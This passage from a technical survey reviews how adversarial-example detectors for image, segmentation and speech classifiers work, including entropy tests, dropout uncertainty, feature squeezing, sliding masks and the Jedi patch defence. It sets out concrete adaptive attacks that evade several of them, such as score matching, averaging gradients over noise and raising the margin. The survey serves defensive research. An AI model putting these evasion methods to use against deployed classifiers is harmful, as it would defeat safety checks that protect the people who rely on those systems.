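Networks can agree on the label and still produce a high U. Predictions of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.6, 0.4) both favour the first class, but they give a U of 0.076, well above the threshold. But when the target leads by a wide margin in every network, its probabilities are all close to 1 and hardly differ. For example, predictions of (0.999, 0.001) and (0.99, 0.01) give a U of only 0.00004. This attack therefore benefits from the flattening of the probabilities that made the first one fail.

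The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On MNIST, the average L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which Carlini and Wagner describe as close to what people can notice. They call this the largest increase that any of the ten detectors required, although their figure for the training-density detector on MNIST is slightly higher, at 3.81. On CIFAR-10, the average change was 1.1, which they put at five times the usual distortion, but the alterations were still invisible. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values of an image, a change of 1.1 is about five grey levels per value.

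A natural explanation for the extra distortion is that an image that fools many random versions of a network has to lie well past the decision boundary, as it would to fool a different network. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples that transfer between networks need about four times the distortion of those that don't. An attacker who didn't know the detector's parameters needed only slightly more distortion. On MNIST, 90% of images made on one network fooled another trained on different data, and raising the average distortion by 15%, to 4.23, increased this to 98%.

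Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten defences that they hadn't completely broken, and named randomisation as the most promising direction for further work. Their evidence supports a modest version of that claim. Randomness removed more of the advantage of knowing the parameters than the other detectors did, and in fact removed most of it, but on photographs the attacker could still make the larger changes needed to evade detection without anyone seeing a difference.

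### Gaps in dropout uncertainty

Dropout may also miss disagreement that a better method would find. Smith and Gal trained an autoencoder that describes each MNIST digit with two numbers, so they could draw its whole range as a flat map. At each point, they rebuilt the image and measured the mutual information of a dropout network's predictions for it. The map looked reasonable near the training digits, but farther away it had holes where the rebuilt images were nonsense and the predictions were still confident and consistent. For example, the network labelled one scribble a 2 with high confidence.

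The holes probably arise because dropout produces variations on a single trained network, and these share many of its mistakes. Networks trained from different random starting points differ more. When Smith and Gal combined a few dropout networks trained this way, some of the holes disappeared. They judged this only by looking at the map and didn't test whether the combination was harder to attack. They also warned that no ensemble is guaranteed to cover all the networks that fit the data.

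Their largest test used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network trained on ImageNet and replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer, so only the end of the network was random. They averaged 20 passes for each prediction. The attacks were FGSM, BIM and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which adds a running average of earlier gradients to each step and had recently won an attack competition. The natural images included some with added random noise. The table gives the AUC in per cent for detectors that treat a high score as a sign of attack. The L∞ budgets are presumably in grey levels.

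| Attack | Budget | Entropy, ordinary network | Entropy, dropout | Mutual information, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5 | 43.9 | 42.6 | 55.7 |
| FGSM | 10 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 52.9 |
| BIM | 5 | 32.2 | 7.1 | 72.8 |
| BIM | 10 | 30.2 | 6.9 | 70.8 |
| MIM | 5 | 34.7 | 4.8 | 65.7 |
| MIM | 10 | 35.0 | 5.3 | 66.1 |

Only mutual information consistently beat guessing, and even its best result, 72.8%, is weak. Entropy did far worse than guessing against the iterative attacks on the dropout network because those attacks made the average prediction more concentrated than it was for most natural photographs.

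An AUC far below 50% is still informative. Flagging low entropy instead of high would have given an AUC of 93% to 95% against BIM and MIM, much higher than mutual information's. Against FGSM, it would have been little better than guessing.

Smith and Gal's success rates for this test don't support their conclusion that dropout makes networks harder to attack, though they also say it doesn't make them safe. BIM with a budget of 5 changed the label of 76% of images on the ordinary network and 90% on the dropout version. Dropout also made this classifier less accurate on natural images, which may account for part of the difference in success rates.

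### Attacks that raise entropy and attacks that lower it

Later work confirms that whether prediction entropy rises or falls depends on the attack. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) trained groups of ten networks and attacked one network from each group, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They kept only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. FGSM raised the entropy of the attacked network's predictions, while PGD lowered it. One reason may be that PGD keeps increasing the loss long after the label has changed.

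FGSM with a much larger step had left Goodfellow and colleagues' network confident in its wrong labels. How confident a fooled network is can therefore depend on the network and the step size as well as the attack.

Schweighofer and colleagues also found that the best measure depended on the attack. The entropy of the group's predictions worked best for FGSM, and measures of disagreement worked best for PGD. However, the attacker had targeted only one of the ten networks, so the other nine had some chance of giving the right answer and exposing the attack. The researchers expected an attack on the whole group to give similar results, because adversarial images transfer well between similar networks, but they didn't run one.

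Schweighofer and colleagues then scored PGD detection again, this time treating low entropy as the sign of an attack. The entropy of the attacked network alone, which had been worse than guessing, became the best measure. They don't recommend it as a defence, because the defender would have to know in advance that the attack makes the network overconfident. They add that an attacker could make the test useless by limiting how far the entropy moves from its original value.

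A defender could flag both unusually high and unusually low entropy, which would catch attacks that don't control entropy. But this test must split its allowed false alarms between the two extremes, and it still passes images with entropy in between, which a C&W attacker can aim for by choosing κ.

Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, treat low entropy as a general property of adversarial images. On natural images, low-entropy predictions are usually right, and the error rate rises with entropy. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images attacked with PGD, the error rate was high even at very low entropy. They also found, across seven attacks at two strengths each, that entropy fell as attacks became stronger, with strength measured by the classifier's loss on the true class.

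Part of that second finding follows from arithmetic. If an attacked image has only two plausible classes and the predicted label has already changed, raising the loss also lowers the entropy. When the true class has a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92 and the entropy is 0.97 bits. When its probability is 0.01, the loss is 4.6 and the entropy is 0.08 bits.

The pattern is weaker for attacks that search for a small change. C&W and DeepFool images had entropies much closer to those of natural images, and on CIFAR-100 the two groups overlapped. Ma and colleagues found no tendency toward low-entropy mistakes when they tested adversarial patches (visible areas that an attacker adds to a picture) covering half of the image on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They think this is because a patch has to work on many images, so the attacker can't tune it to make the network confident about each one.

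Ma and colleagues' own detector passes an image only if its prediction entropy and its loss on a second, self-supervised task are both below thresholds based on averages for natural images. A confident adversarial image easily meets the entropy condition, so it can be detected only by its loss on the second task. The combined rule had a detection accuracy of 83% to 88% for the seven attacks they tried on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues don't give a false-positive rate or show how much the entropy condition contributes.

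They use the low-entropy pattern mainly to repair images. Their method first adjusts a suspicious image to raise the prediction's entropy, which weakens the wrong prediction, and then adjusts the image again to lower the entropy, in the hope that the model will settle on the right one. On one CIFAR-10 network, this restored accuracy against PGD to 62%. Accuracy was 19% against a stronger attack that accounted for the repair process.

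They also tried an attack that adds entropy to the attacker's goal:

classification loss − second task's loss + σ · entropy

The attacker maximises this sum, in which σ sets the weight of entropy. Raising σ first strengthened the attack, then weakened it. Ma and colleagues take the need to tune σ as evidence of robustness, but an attacker can try several values. A weighted sum may also waste perturbation in the way Bryniarski and colleagues described.

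### Street scenes and spoken digits

Researchers have also tried this idea in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel, so each pixel has its own entropy. In *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, Maag and Fischer (2023) averaged the entropy, two similar measures and the probability of each class over the whole image. They trained a logistic regression on these averages, using natural images and images from one mild attack that pushed each pixel's prediction towards its least likely class, and then tested it on other attacks.

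Accuracy reached 100% in some cases, with the threshold chosen to maximize it. One attack removed pedestrians from street scenes and changed relatively few pixels, but the detector still achieved up to 97% accuracy on it. Iterated FGSM without a target class was harder to detect, although it altered the segmentation severely. It produced large areas of a single wrong class, with little uncertainty except at their edges, so the average entropy fell instead of rising.

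This failure is predictable because logistic regression gives each measure one fixed weight. The training attack had mostly raised entropy, so a drop in entropy would tend to make an image look more natural to the detector. Maag and Fischer assume that the attacker knows the segmentation network but not the detector, and they did not test an attack against both.

Speech recognition gave nearly the opposite result from the cats and dogs experiment. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) used PGD to make a recogniser transcribe a chosen sequence of digits instead of the spoken one. Their detector scored each recording by its highest entropy at any moment. Its AUC was between 97.8% and 99.8% across four types of network and two perturbation budgets. With dropout, mutual information had an AUC of only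 49.8% at the larger budget and 41.1% at the smaller one.

One difference is that the attacks only partly succeeded against the three network types that produce several predictions. Even at large budgets, the recogniser got only 40% to 70% of the attacker's words right. Such an attack probably leaves the network uncertain at some point in the recording, and one such point is enough for a detector that uses the highest entropy. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary network was much easier to fool and its entropy was almost as good a signal.

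An ensemble of five separately trained networks did much better than dropout on mutual information, with AUCs of 99.3% and 96.4%. That fits Smith and Gal's view that dropout misses much of the disagreement. The result may also reflect the attack, which computed each gradient from only one sampled network because using several had weakened it. The other networks in the ensemble could then expose the attack. No attack in this study tried to lower the entropy or the disagreement.

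### Training a network to spread the remaining probability

Instead of taking a network's entropy as it comes, a defender can train the network so that its probabilities reveal more. Pang and colleagues did this in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2018). Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy −log p for the true class, which rewards a high probability for that class but ignores how the rest is divided. Their reverse cross-entropy works on the other classes. For N classes and true class y, it is

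−(1 / (N − 1)) · Σ log qᵢ, summed over every class i except y

where the q values are the network's probabilities during training. The loss is smallest when the true class gets a probability of 0 and all the others get equal shares. After training, the classifier reverses the sign of its raw scores, so the true class comes out on top and the wrong classes remain level with one another.

One of the detector's scores leaves out the top class, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and takes their entropy. Suppose a natural image gives class probabilities of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). The last three become equal thirds, with an entropy of 1.58 bits, the maximum for three classes. An attack that moves the image from the first class to the second might leave (0.03, 0.95, 0.01, 0.01). Without the top class, the others become (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), with an entropy of 1.37 bits. The entropy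 is lower because the original class is still more probable than the other two. A low score therefore suggests an attack, however confident the network is in its label.

Pang and colleagues reported better detection on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including against attackers who knew about the defence. But reverse cross-entropy training also gives these attackers an exact target. The pattern (0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01) belongs to a natural image of the second class and gets a perfect score. An attacker can use ordinary gradient descent to minimise the distance between the network's output and that pattern. The training can make such an image harder to reach, but the detector could not recognise it as adversarial.

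## Detectors that alter the image and watch the prediction

An adversarial image can receive a natural-looking prediction, but that prediction may change when the image is altered. A photograph of a cat usually keeps its label after a slight blur or a rounding of its colours. A minimal attack such as C&W stops just past the boundary between two classes, so the same slight change can push the image back. Several detectors therefore alter each image and flag it if the prediction changes too much. Li and Li's 3 × 3 averaging was an early related method, and the dropout detector varies the network instead of the image. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a growing body of such work, which measures instability by entropy, by the variance of the predictions or by changes of label.

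### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, simplify the image in up to three ways:

- Colour-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of 2ᵇ levels. With b = 5 there are 32 levels, and 0.400 and 0.402 both become 12/31, or 0.387. But 0.410 becomes 13/31, or 0.419, so rounding can also enlarge a change that crosses from one level to the next.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, which removes isolated extreme values.
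- Non-local means looks for similar patches over a wider area and averages them, so noise cancels while edges stay sharp.

The classifier then labels the original and each squeezed version. The detector compares the two sets of probabilities by their L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences:

score = Σ |pᵢ(image) − pᵢ(squeezed image)|

The score ranges from 0, when the two predictions are identical, to 2, when they assign full probability to different classes. The detector uses the largest score from any squeezer because different squeezers work on different attacks.

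Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image the probabilities (0.04, 0.93, 0.03). After rounding the pixel values, the probabilities are (0.10, 0.86, 0.04), a distance of 0.06 + 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.14 from the original probabilities. After non-local means they are (0.45, 0.51, 0.04), a distance of 0.84. After median smoothing they are (0.81, 0.15, 0.04), a distance of 1.56. The largest distance, 1.56, exceeds the threshold of 1.14 for CIFAR-10, so the detector flags the image.

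Setting the threshold requires only natural images. Xu and colleagues set it so that no more than 5% of their training images exceeded it, then tested the detector on up to eleven attacks per dataset, none designed to evade the detector.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Attacks caught | Natural images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour, median | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour, median, non-local means | 1.14 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
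| ImageNet | 5-bit colour, median, non-local means | 1.21 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The thresholds show that the premise holds better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. MNIST digits are almost black and white already, so squeezing hardly affects the classifier's predictions. On CIFAR-10, squeezing changed the prediction by more than 1.14 for about one in twenty natural photographs, and median smoothing alone cut the classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 89.3%. At a stricter false-positive rate of 1.28%, the detector caught only 62% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10.

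Feature squeezing's strengths are nearly the reverse of a frequency detector's. On CIFAR-10 it caught every L2 C&W image and 77% of DeepFool images, but only 55% of BIM images and 21% of FGSM images. Xu and colleagues suspect that the larger perturbations of FGSM and BIM survive the squeezing. Each rate comes from about 50 images, so the figures are approximate.

### Optimising over the squeezers

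In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked an early version of the detector that used colour-depth reduction and median smoothing. They ran one copy of the classifier on the image and another on its smoothed version, and followed the gradients from both. Colour-depth reduction rounds pixel values, and rounding has no useful gradient, so they left that step out of the gradient calculation. They then checked candidate images against the full detector and restarted the search from several random points.

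The attack succeeded on every image. The table gives the average L2 change it needed, with 1-bit colour for MNIST and 3-bit colour for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median smoothing (2 × 2) | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Colour-depth reduction | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Adding smoothing made the detector almost no harder to evade. On CIFAR-10, the attack on the combined detector needed less distortion than the attack on rounding alone. An image that evades the combined detector almost always has to survive the rounding too, so the search against rounding alone probably missed smaller solutions. A change of 0.601, spread evenly over the image, is under three grey levels per value. The resulting images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for their natural originals, so the detector rated them as more stable than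 the originals.

Xu and colleagues responded by using a more accurate MNIST classifier and lowering the threshold from 0.3076 to 0.0029. The attack by He and colleagues then succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted as success. When Xu and colleagues clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, a common limit for MNIST, success fell to 1%. They also varied the rounding cutoff at random, which cut the success rate without clipping from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three cutoffs at once raised that rate to 46.5%, but the changes were larger and often obvious.

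Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, showed that an attacker doesn't need to optimise over the squeezers. They raised κ, the margin by which C&W makes the wrong class lead, and tested the images on the newer detector. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that fooled both the classifier and the detector rose from 32% at κ = 10 to 96% at κ = 50, while the average L2 change rose from 0.27 to 1.42. A change of 1.42 is less than the 1.74 from shifting every value by 8/255, but more than twice what He and colleagues needed against the earlier version.

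On MNIST, a variant of C&W that also limits the sum of the absolute changes succeeded 97% of the time at κ = 40. The 68% in Xu and colleagues' test was therefore due more to the search than to the detector. But the variant's largest change to each image averaged 0.97, enough to turn a black pixel almost white.

The limit of 0.3 does hinder attackers on MNIST. Rounding to one bit turns values below 0.5 black and the rest white. A pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8 can't cross that cutoff with a change of 0.3, and most MNIST pixels lie in those ranges. The rounded digit therefore stays almost the same whatever search the attacker uses. Photographs have values across the whole range and are rounded to more levels, so a much smaller change can move a pixel to a different level.

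Combining unrelated detectors didn't help much either, although Hendrycks and Gimpel had recommended combinations. Warren He and colleagues combined three on CIFAR-10: Gong and colleagues' separate network, the detector that reads the classifier's internal layers, and the one based on training density. Fooling all three raised the average L2 change from 0.11 to 0.18. One reason is that images made to evade one detector often evade others. Those made to evade only the internal-layer detector also evaded the density detector 92% of the time and Gong's 51%.

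### Entropy before and after rounding

Ryu and Choi's 2024 detector also reduces colour depth by rounding pixel values, but it doesn't use the classifier's prediction. It computes the entropy of the image's red, green and blue values, counted together, before and after rounding, and flags the image if the difference exceeds a threshold. The idea is that a perturbation adds new pixel values, which raise the entropy, and rounding removes them.

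With rounding to seven bits and a false-positive rate of 2.5%, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 98% on ImageNet when the attacker didn't know about it. It took 0.0004 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.028 for feature squeezing.

The entropies explain why it did so well. Natural CIFAR-10 images averaged 7.3 bits, FGSM images about 8.2 and C&W images about 11.5. An ordinary image file has only 256 levels for each value, which limits its entropy to log₂ 256, or 8 bits, so the adversarial images must have contained fractional values that such a file can't store. A CIFAR-10 image has an entropy of 11.6 bits if all 3,072 of its values differ, so nearly every value in the C&W images was unique.

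The thresholds support this reading. Rounding from eight bits to seven merges the 256 levels in pairs, leaving 128. This lowers the entropy of an ordinary file by at most 1 bit, and by exactly 1 bit only if both levels in every pair are equally common. The thresholds were near that limit, at 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and just over 0.999 for ImageNet, so the detector is close to a test of whether the input came from an ordinary image file.

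Ryu and Choi did test attacks restricted to whole grey levels, with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, and report catching more than 90% of them. That is hard to reconcile with the limit of 1 bit, because each flagged image would have to fall in the narrow gap between the threshold and 1. Floating-point error may explain the result. Computers store fractions such as 4/255 inexactly, so two calculations of the same grey level can differ in the last digit, and the detector would count them as different values. Saving the images to a file would remove these differences.

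If the classifier accepts only ordinary image files, attackers have to save their images, which rounds the pixel values to whole levels. Carlini and Wagner rounded all their adversarial images this way. Where rounding weakened an attack, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time, and this search never failed. Xu and colleagues also rounded their test images to eight bits, so fractional pixel values can't explain the success of feature squeezing.

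*Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) used image entropy differently, to choose how coarsely to round each image's pixel values. It rounded them to two levels if the image's entropy was below 4 bits, four levels if it was between 4 and 5, and six if it was above 5. The detector's F1 score was 95.7% for images with entropy up to 5 bits and 85.8% for those with higher entropy, which it also smoothed.

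### Sliding Mask Confidence Entropy

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, cover part of the image instead of simplifying all of it. Their detector works as follows:

1. Place a dark square, for example 7 × 7 pixels, in the top-left corner.
2. Run the classifier on the covered image and compute the entropy of its predicted probabilities.
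3. Slide the square across and down the image, repeating the second step at each position.
4. Average the entropies, and flag the image if the average exceeds a threshold, by default 0.1 bits.

For n positions and m classes, the score is

SMCE = (1/n) Σᵢ ( −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ )

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of class j with the square at position i. Suppose there are two classes and four positions. If the classifier gives (0.99, 0.01) every time, each entropy is 0.08 bits and so is the average, which passes. If two positions instead give (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), with entropies of 0.88 and 1, the average is 0.51 and the detector flags the image.

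The score's formula doesn't compare predictions across mask positions, although Li and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much confidence and labels change under the mask. If half the positions give class probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) and the other half give (0.01, 0.99), the label changes repeatedly but the score is only 0.08. In Smith and Gal's terms, the score measures ambiguity, not disagreement. An image that is ambiguous without any mask also scores high, so some of the signal may be ordinary prediction entropy. Li and colleagues don't report how much the mask adds.

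They tested only on CIFAR-10, using ten attacks that didn't include C&W. For most attacks, they used 100 adversarial and 100 natural images. The table gives results for a 7 × 7 mask and a ResNet-18 classifier with 96% accuracy. The last column is calculated from the precision and detection rate they report.

| Attack | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Natural images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 96% | 97% | 5% |
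| DeepFool | 90% | 95% | 15% |
| FGSM | 85.5% | 93% | 22% |
| PGD | 76% | 75% | 23% |
| One-pixel | 73.5% | 77% | 30% |
| BIM | 62.5% | 81% | 56% |

Most of these false-positive rates are too high for practical use. The results also overstate the detector's performance, because Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and kept the best. PGD and BIM make the classifier confident in its wrong label, which probably explains why they are harder to detect than DeepFool. With a weaker classifier, a ResNet-18 with 80.8% accuracy, detection accuracy fell to 73.5% for DeepFool and 62% for PGD, because predictions on natural images were also uncertain.

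Li and colleagues compare their detector's 76% accuracy against PGD with about 47% for adversarial training. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is accuracy at sorting images into two groups, where guessing gives 50%, and the second is the share of attacks that a ten-class classifier resists.

They give no running time, but it depends on how far the square moves at each step, because every position requires another run of the classifier. Their illustration has 16 positions. Moving a 7 × 7 square one pixel at a time across a 32 × 32 image would take 26 × 26 = 676 runs.

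The experiments also didn't include an attacker who knows the method. Covering pixels doesn't block the gradient through the rest of the image, so such an attacker could lower the sum of −log pᵢₜ over all positions, where pᵢₜ is the probability of the wrong class t with the square at position i. This would push the model towards a confident wrong label wherever the square falls. If only two classes are plausible and the wrong one leads by 5 in raw score at every position, the SMCE is 0.06 bits, below the default threshold. The experiments don't show how much distortion this attack would need.

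### Making the false label stable

Published attacks on similar detectors suggest that it would be feasible. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes two general tools for it. If an alteration has no useful gradient, as with rounding, the attacker applies the real alteration when running the classifier but treats it as a smooth function, often as no change at all, when computing the gradient. If the alteration is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws r₁ to rₙ:

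average gradient = (1/n) Σ ∇J(x + rᵢ)

Each step then favours changes that work under most of the alterations, not just one.

An adversarial image may be caught even if its predicted class stays the same when the image is altered. *The Odds are Odd*, a detector from 2019, adds random noise to the image and measures how far the predicted class's lead in raw score falls. For example, a natural image whose lead falls from 6 to 5 passes, but the detector flags an adversarial image whose lead falls from 12 to 5. It catches C&W images because they lie close to a decision boundary, and PGD images because their lead is abnormally large to begin with. The detector's designers had also tried PGD with gradients averaged over noise, but it rarely evaded detection because it still aimed for the largest possible lead.

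The successful attack aimed for a normal lead. It picked a natural image xₜ from another class and minimised

‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖²

so that all of the adversarial image's raw scores matched those of a real photograph. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, where the original paper had claimed 71% detection, this always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the images. Averaging the same objective over noise reduced detection to zero, below the false-positive rate.

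*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) tried to make the attacker's task harder by checking images for two properties at once. Random noise tends not to change the model's prediction for a natural image, but a deliberate search can find a nearby adversarial version. The detector treats an image that lacks either property as suspect. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* defeated this detector too, along with the other twelve defences it examined.

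More recent results are similar. *TriScore* (2026) combines three tests for unusual inputs, one of which compares the predictions for an image, its mirror image and a slightly cropped copy. As this comparison assumes, mirroring and cropping left the labels of most natural images (86% to 97%) unchanged. But a 40-step adaptive attack at 4/255 fooled the classifiers almost every time. With the detector set to a 5% false positive rate, the attack evaded it on 85% to 99% of images, depending on the classifier.

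Defences that classify the altered image, instead of using it to detect attacks, have the same weakness. *DRIFT* (2025) found that accuracy with JPEG compression, or with a random series of alterations, fell close to zero under adaptive attacks. Its own filtering defence kept about 60% accuracy on one ImageNet classifier at 4/255, which suggests that some alterations are much harder to optimise over than others.

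Adversarially trained classifiers may also be harder targets, because it is hard to make an image produce the same raw scores as one from another class. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* predicts that its score-matching attack would fail against them, but does not establish how well the noise test would work with such a classifier. With ordinary classifiers, feature squeezing still detects minimal attacks well when the attacker doesn't expect it, and one-bit rounding is still an obstacle to attacks on MNIST within a limit of 0.3. The mask detector's results apply only when the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and the colour-entropy results give little reason to expect detection once an attacker saves the image as an ordinary file.

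## Image entropy as a sign of adversarial patches

Image entropy has a better chance against adversarial patches, which replace part of a picture instead of faintly changing all of it. A patch is a region where the attacker can set the pixels to any values. If a mask m is 1 inside the region and 0 everywhere else, and P holds the patch's pixels, the attacked image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · P

An attacker can print a patch and place it in front of a camera without touching the image file. According to *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), Brown and colleagues first demonstrated a trained patch in 2017. The same patch worked on many images and made the classifier report whatever class the attacker chose. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list later physical attacks that use stickers, clothing and light.

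Many patches target object detectors, networks that locate and name each object in a picture. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hiding attacks, which make the detector miss a real object such as a pedestrian, from appearing attacks, which make it mistake the patch for an object.

### Why patches tend to have high entropy

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) built *Jedi*, which they believe is the first defence to locate patches by image entropy. They argue that a patch must hold a lot of information in a small area because it has to fool the network on many different images. Natural images are more predictable, because neighbouring parts carry information about each other.

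The entropy of a window depends on how often each pixel value occurs in it. In a 4 × 4 window, the entropy is 0 bits if all 16 pixels have the value 120. If half are 120, a quarter 121 and a quarter 122, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If all 16 values differ, it is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, the maximum for a window of this size. In a 50 × 50 window with 256 grey levels, random noise has an entropy of about 7.9 bits, close to the maximum of 8.

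Tarchoun and colleagues compared 50 × 50 crops of photographs with equally sized pieces of adversarial patches. The patch pieces had a mean entropy at least 30% higher, although the two distributions overlapped slightly. The researchers also tracked one patch as they optimised it from a uniform square. Its entropy soon passed the average for natural crops and approached that of random noise.

These measurements support the use of entropy better than they support the explanation. The formula ignores pixel positions, so a smooth ramp from black to white that uses all the grey levels equally has an entropy of 8 bits, even though each pixel is easy to predict from the last. Entropy may also rise during optimisation simply because ordinary patch attacks don't reward using few colours, so the search can spread the pixel values out even where the attack doesn't need it.

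### How Jedi finds and removes a patch

Jedi processes each image before the classifier or object detector receives it:

1. Slide a window across the image and compute the entropy at each position, which gives a heat map.
2. Keep only the positions where the entropy exceeds a threshold.
3. Remove small, scattered clusters, which usually come from the edges of natural objects.
4. Pass the remaining map through an autoencoder, which fills in the likely shape of the whole patch.
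5. Replace the pixels in that shape with weighted averages of nearby pixels, working inwards from the boundary. This is called inpainting.

The threshold is

μ + (w₁ + w₂) · σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entropy in clean images. The defender sets w₁ according to how much risk is acceptable, and w₂ depends on the entropy of the current image. If clean windows average 5 bits with a standard deviation of 1, and the weights are 1 and 0.5, the threshold is 6.5 bits. Tarchoun and colleagues had tried a fixed threshold, but one that suited one image often didn't suit another.

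The autoencoder has a single hidden layer of 100 units. It trains on masks showing likely positions, sizes and shapes of patches, so it learns the outlines of patches but not their contents. The whole process uses only the image, and a defender can add it to an existing network without retraining that network.

### Results in the original tests

Tarchoun and colleagues counted a patch as found if the overlap between Jedi's mask and the true patch was more than half of the area the two covered together. Jedi found 87% of patches on ImageNet, 91% on Pascal VOC (photographs of everyday scenes) and 93% on CASIA (indoor images of people). It found only 39% on INRIA (outdoor pictures of people), where the patches were "naturalistic", meaning that an image generator had made them look like real objects. The paper's headline average of 90% matches the mean of the first three results, and including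 INRIA would lower it to 78%.

The next table shows the protected networks' accuracy on the first two datasets and average precision (AP) on the others, in per cent. AP measures how completely and correctly an object detector finds objects. All of these tests, including the one on INRIA, used ordinary patches.

| Dataset | No patch | Patch | Patch, with Jedi | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
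| ImageNet | 74.1 | 39.3 | 64.3 | 72% |
| Pascal VOC | 72.2 | 26.9 | 66.4 | 87% |
| CASIA | 91.5 | 39.6 | 88.2 | 94% |
| INRIA | 53.2 | 12.2 | 28.0 | 39% |

On ImageNet, Jedi restored the correct answer for 67% of successful attacks. It also changed 2.8% of the correct answers to wrong ones on images where the patch had failed. This is the closest the main paper comes to reporting a false-alarm rate, but every image in that test contained a patch. A defender would also need to know how often Jedi erases part of an image that has no patch.

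The paper also compares Jedi with PatchCleanser, a certified defence, which can prove for some images that no patch within its assumptions will change the answer. In a fast setting, PatchCleanser labelled 57% of the attacked ImageNet images correctly but could give this proof for only 5%. A slower setting matched Jedi's 64% but took about ten times as long. Jedi did better for its running time, but it offers no such guarantee.

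### Foliage, text and other busy scenes

Natural parts of an image can also have varied pixels. Jedi's filter for scattered clusters relies on natural high-entropy areas being mostly edges. This holds for the outline of a car against the sky, but a hedge or a gravel path can fill a large connected area with varied pixels. Raising the entropy threshold for busy images would avoid some false alarms but let more patches through.

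The results above fit this concern. Tarchoun and colleagues describe INRIA as an outdoor, high-entropy setting and CASIA as a controlled indoor one, and Jedi recovered much less of the lost accuracy on INRIA. This is only indirect evidence, because the object detector was also much less accurate on INRIA without any attack. Pascal VOC images range from clear skies to forests and city streets, but the paper doesn't break down its results by type of scene.

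Text should cause fewer false alarms than foliage. A page that is 10% black and 90% white has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, however small the letters are. Blur and uneven lighting add shades of grey, but plain text has far fewer common values than leaves. A detector that looks for edges would have more trouble with text. Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) built one on the idea that patches are high-entropy regions with many edges and details. On images that contained patches, its masks overlapped the true patches by more than 88%, but this doesn't show how it handles a page of print.

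False alarms matter more when the defence erases what it flags. Filling in a bush may do no harm, but filling in a pedestrian's patterned coat could hide the pedestrian. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with printed patches, a defence that doesn't use entropy often mistook people for patches.

### Patches with limited entropy

An attacker who knows about Jedi could try to make a patch with fewer distinct pixel values. Tarchoun and colleagues tested this on Pascal VOC with an attack that limited the patch's entropy. The attack checked the entropy at regular intervals. If it was over the limit, the attack picked several colours at random and, for each one, made a version of the patch that replaced it with the most similar remaining colour. The attack kept the version that fooled the classifier most often and repeated the process until the patch met the limit.

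Tarchoun and colleagues tried limiting the patch's entropy to 7 and 5 bits, equivalent to 128 and 32 equally common values. The limited patches partly evaded Jedi, but the attack's success rate fell from 64% to 8%, presumably at the stricter limit. They concluded that patches may inherently need high entropy, but said this still needs theoretical proof. Zheng and colleagues also found that suppressing a patch's entropy made it less effective, and rated Jedi among the defences relatively robust to adaptive attacks.

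However, the 8% could also reflect a weak search. Tarchoun and colleagues lowered entropy by merging random colours, a crude method they used because Shannon entropy is computed from counts and so has no usable gradient. SPAM also relies on counts, and Bryniarski and colleagues solved the problem there by replacing them with a smooth approximation. An attacker could do the same with the pixel-value counts used to compute entropy.

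*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes an attack with few colours, Robust Physical Perturbations, which uses black and white blocks and has high success rates. A pattern with only two pixel values has at most 1 bit of entropy, although a camera would add some variation. The entropy-limited test therefore shows that one method of simplifying patches ruined them, not that every low-entropy patch must fail.

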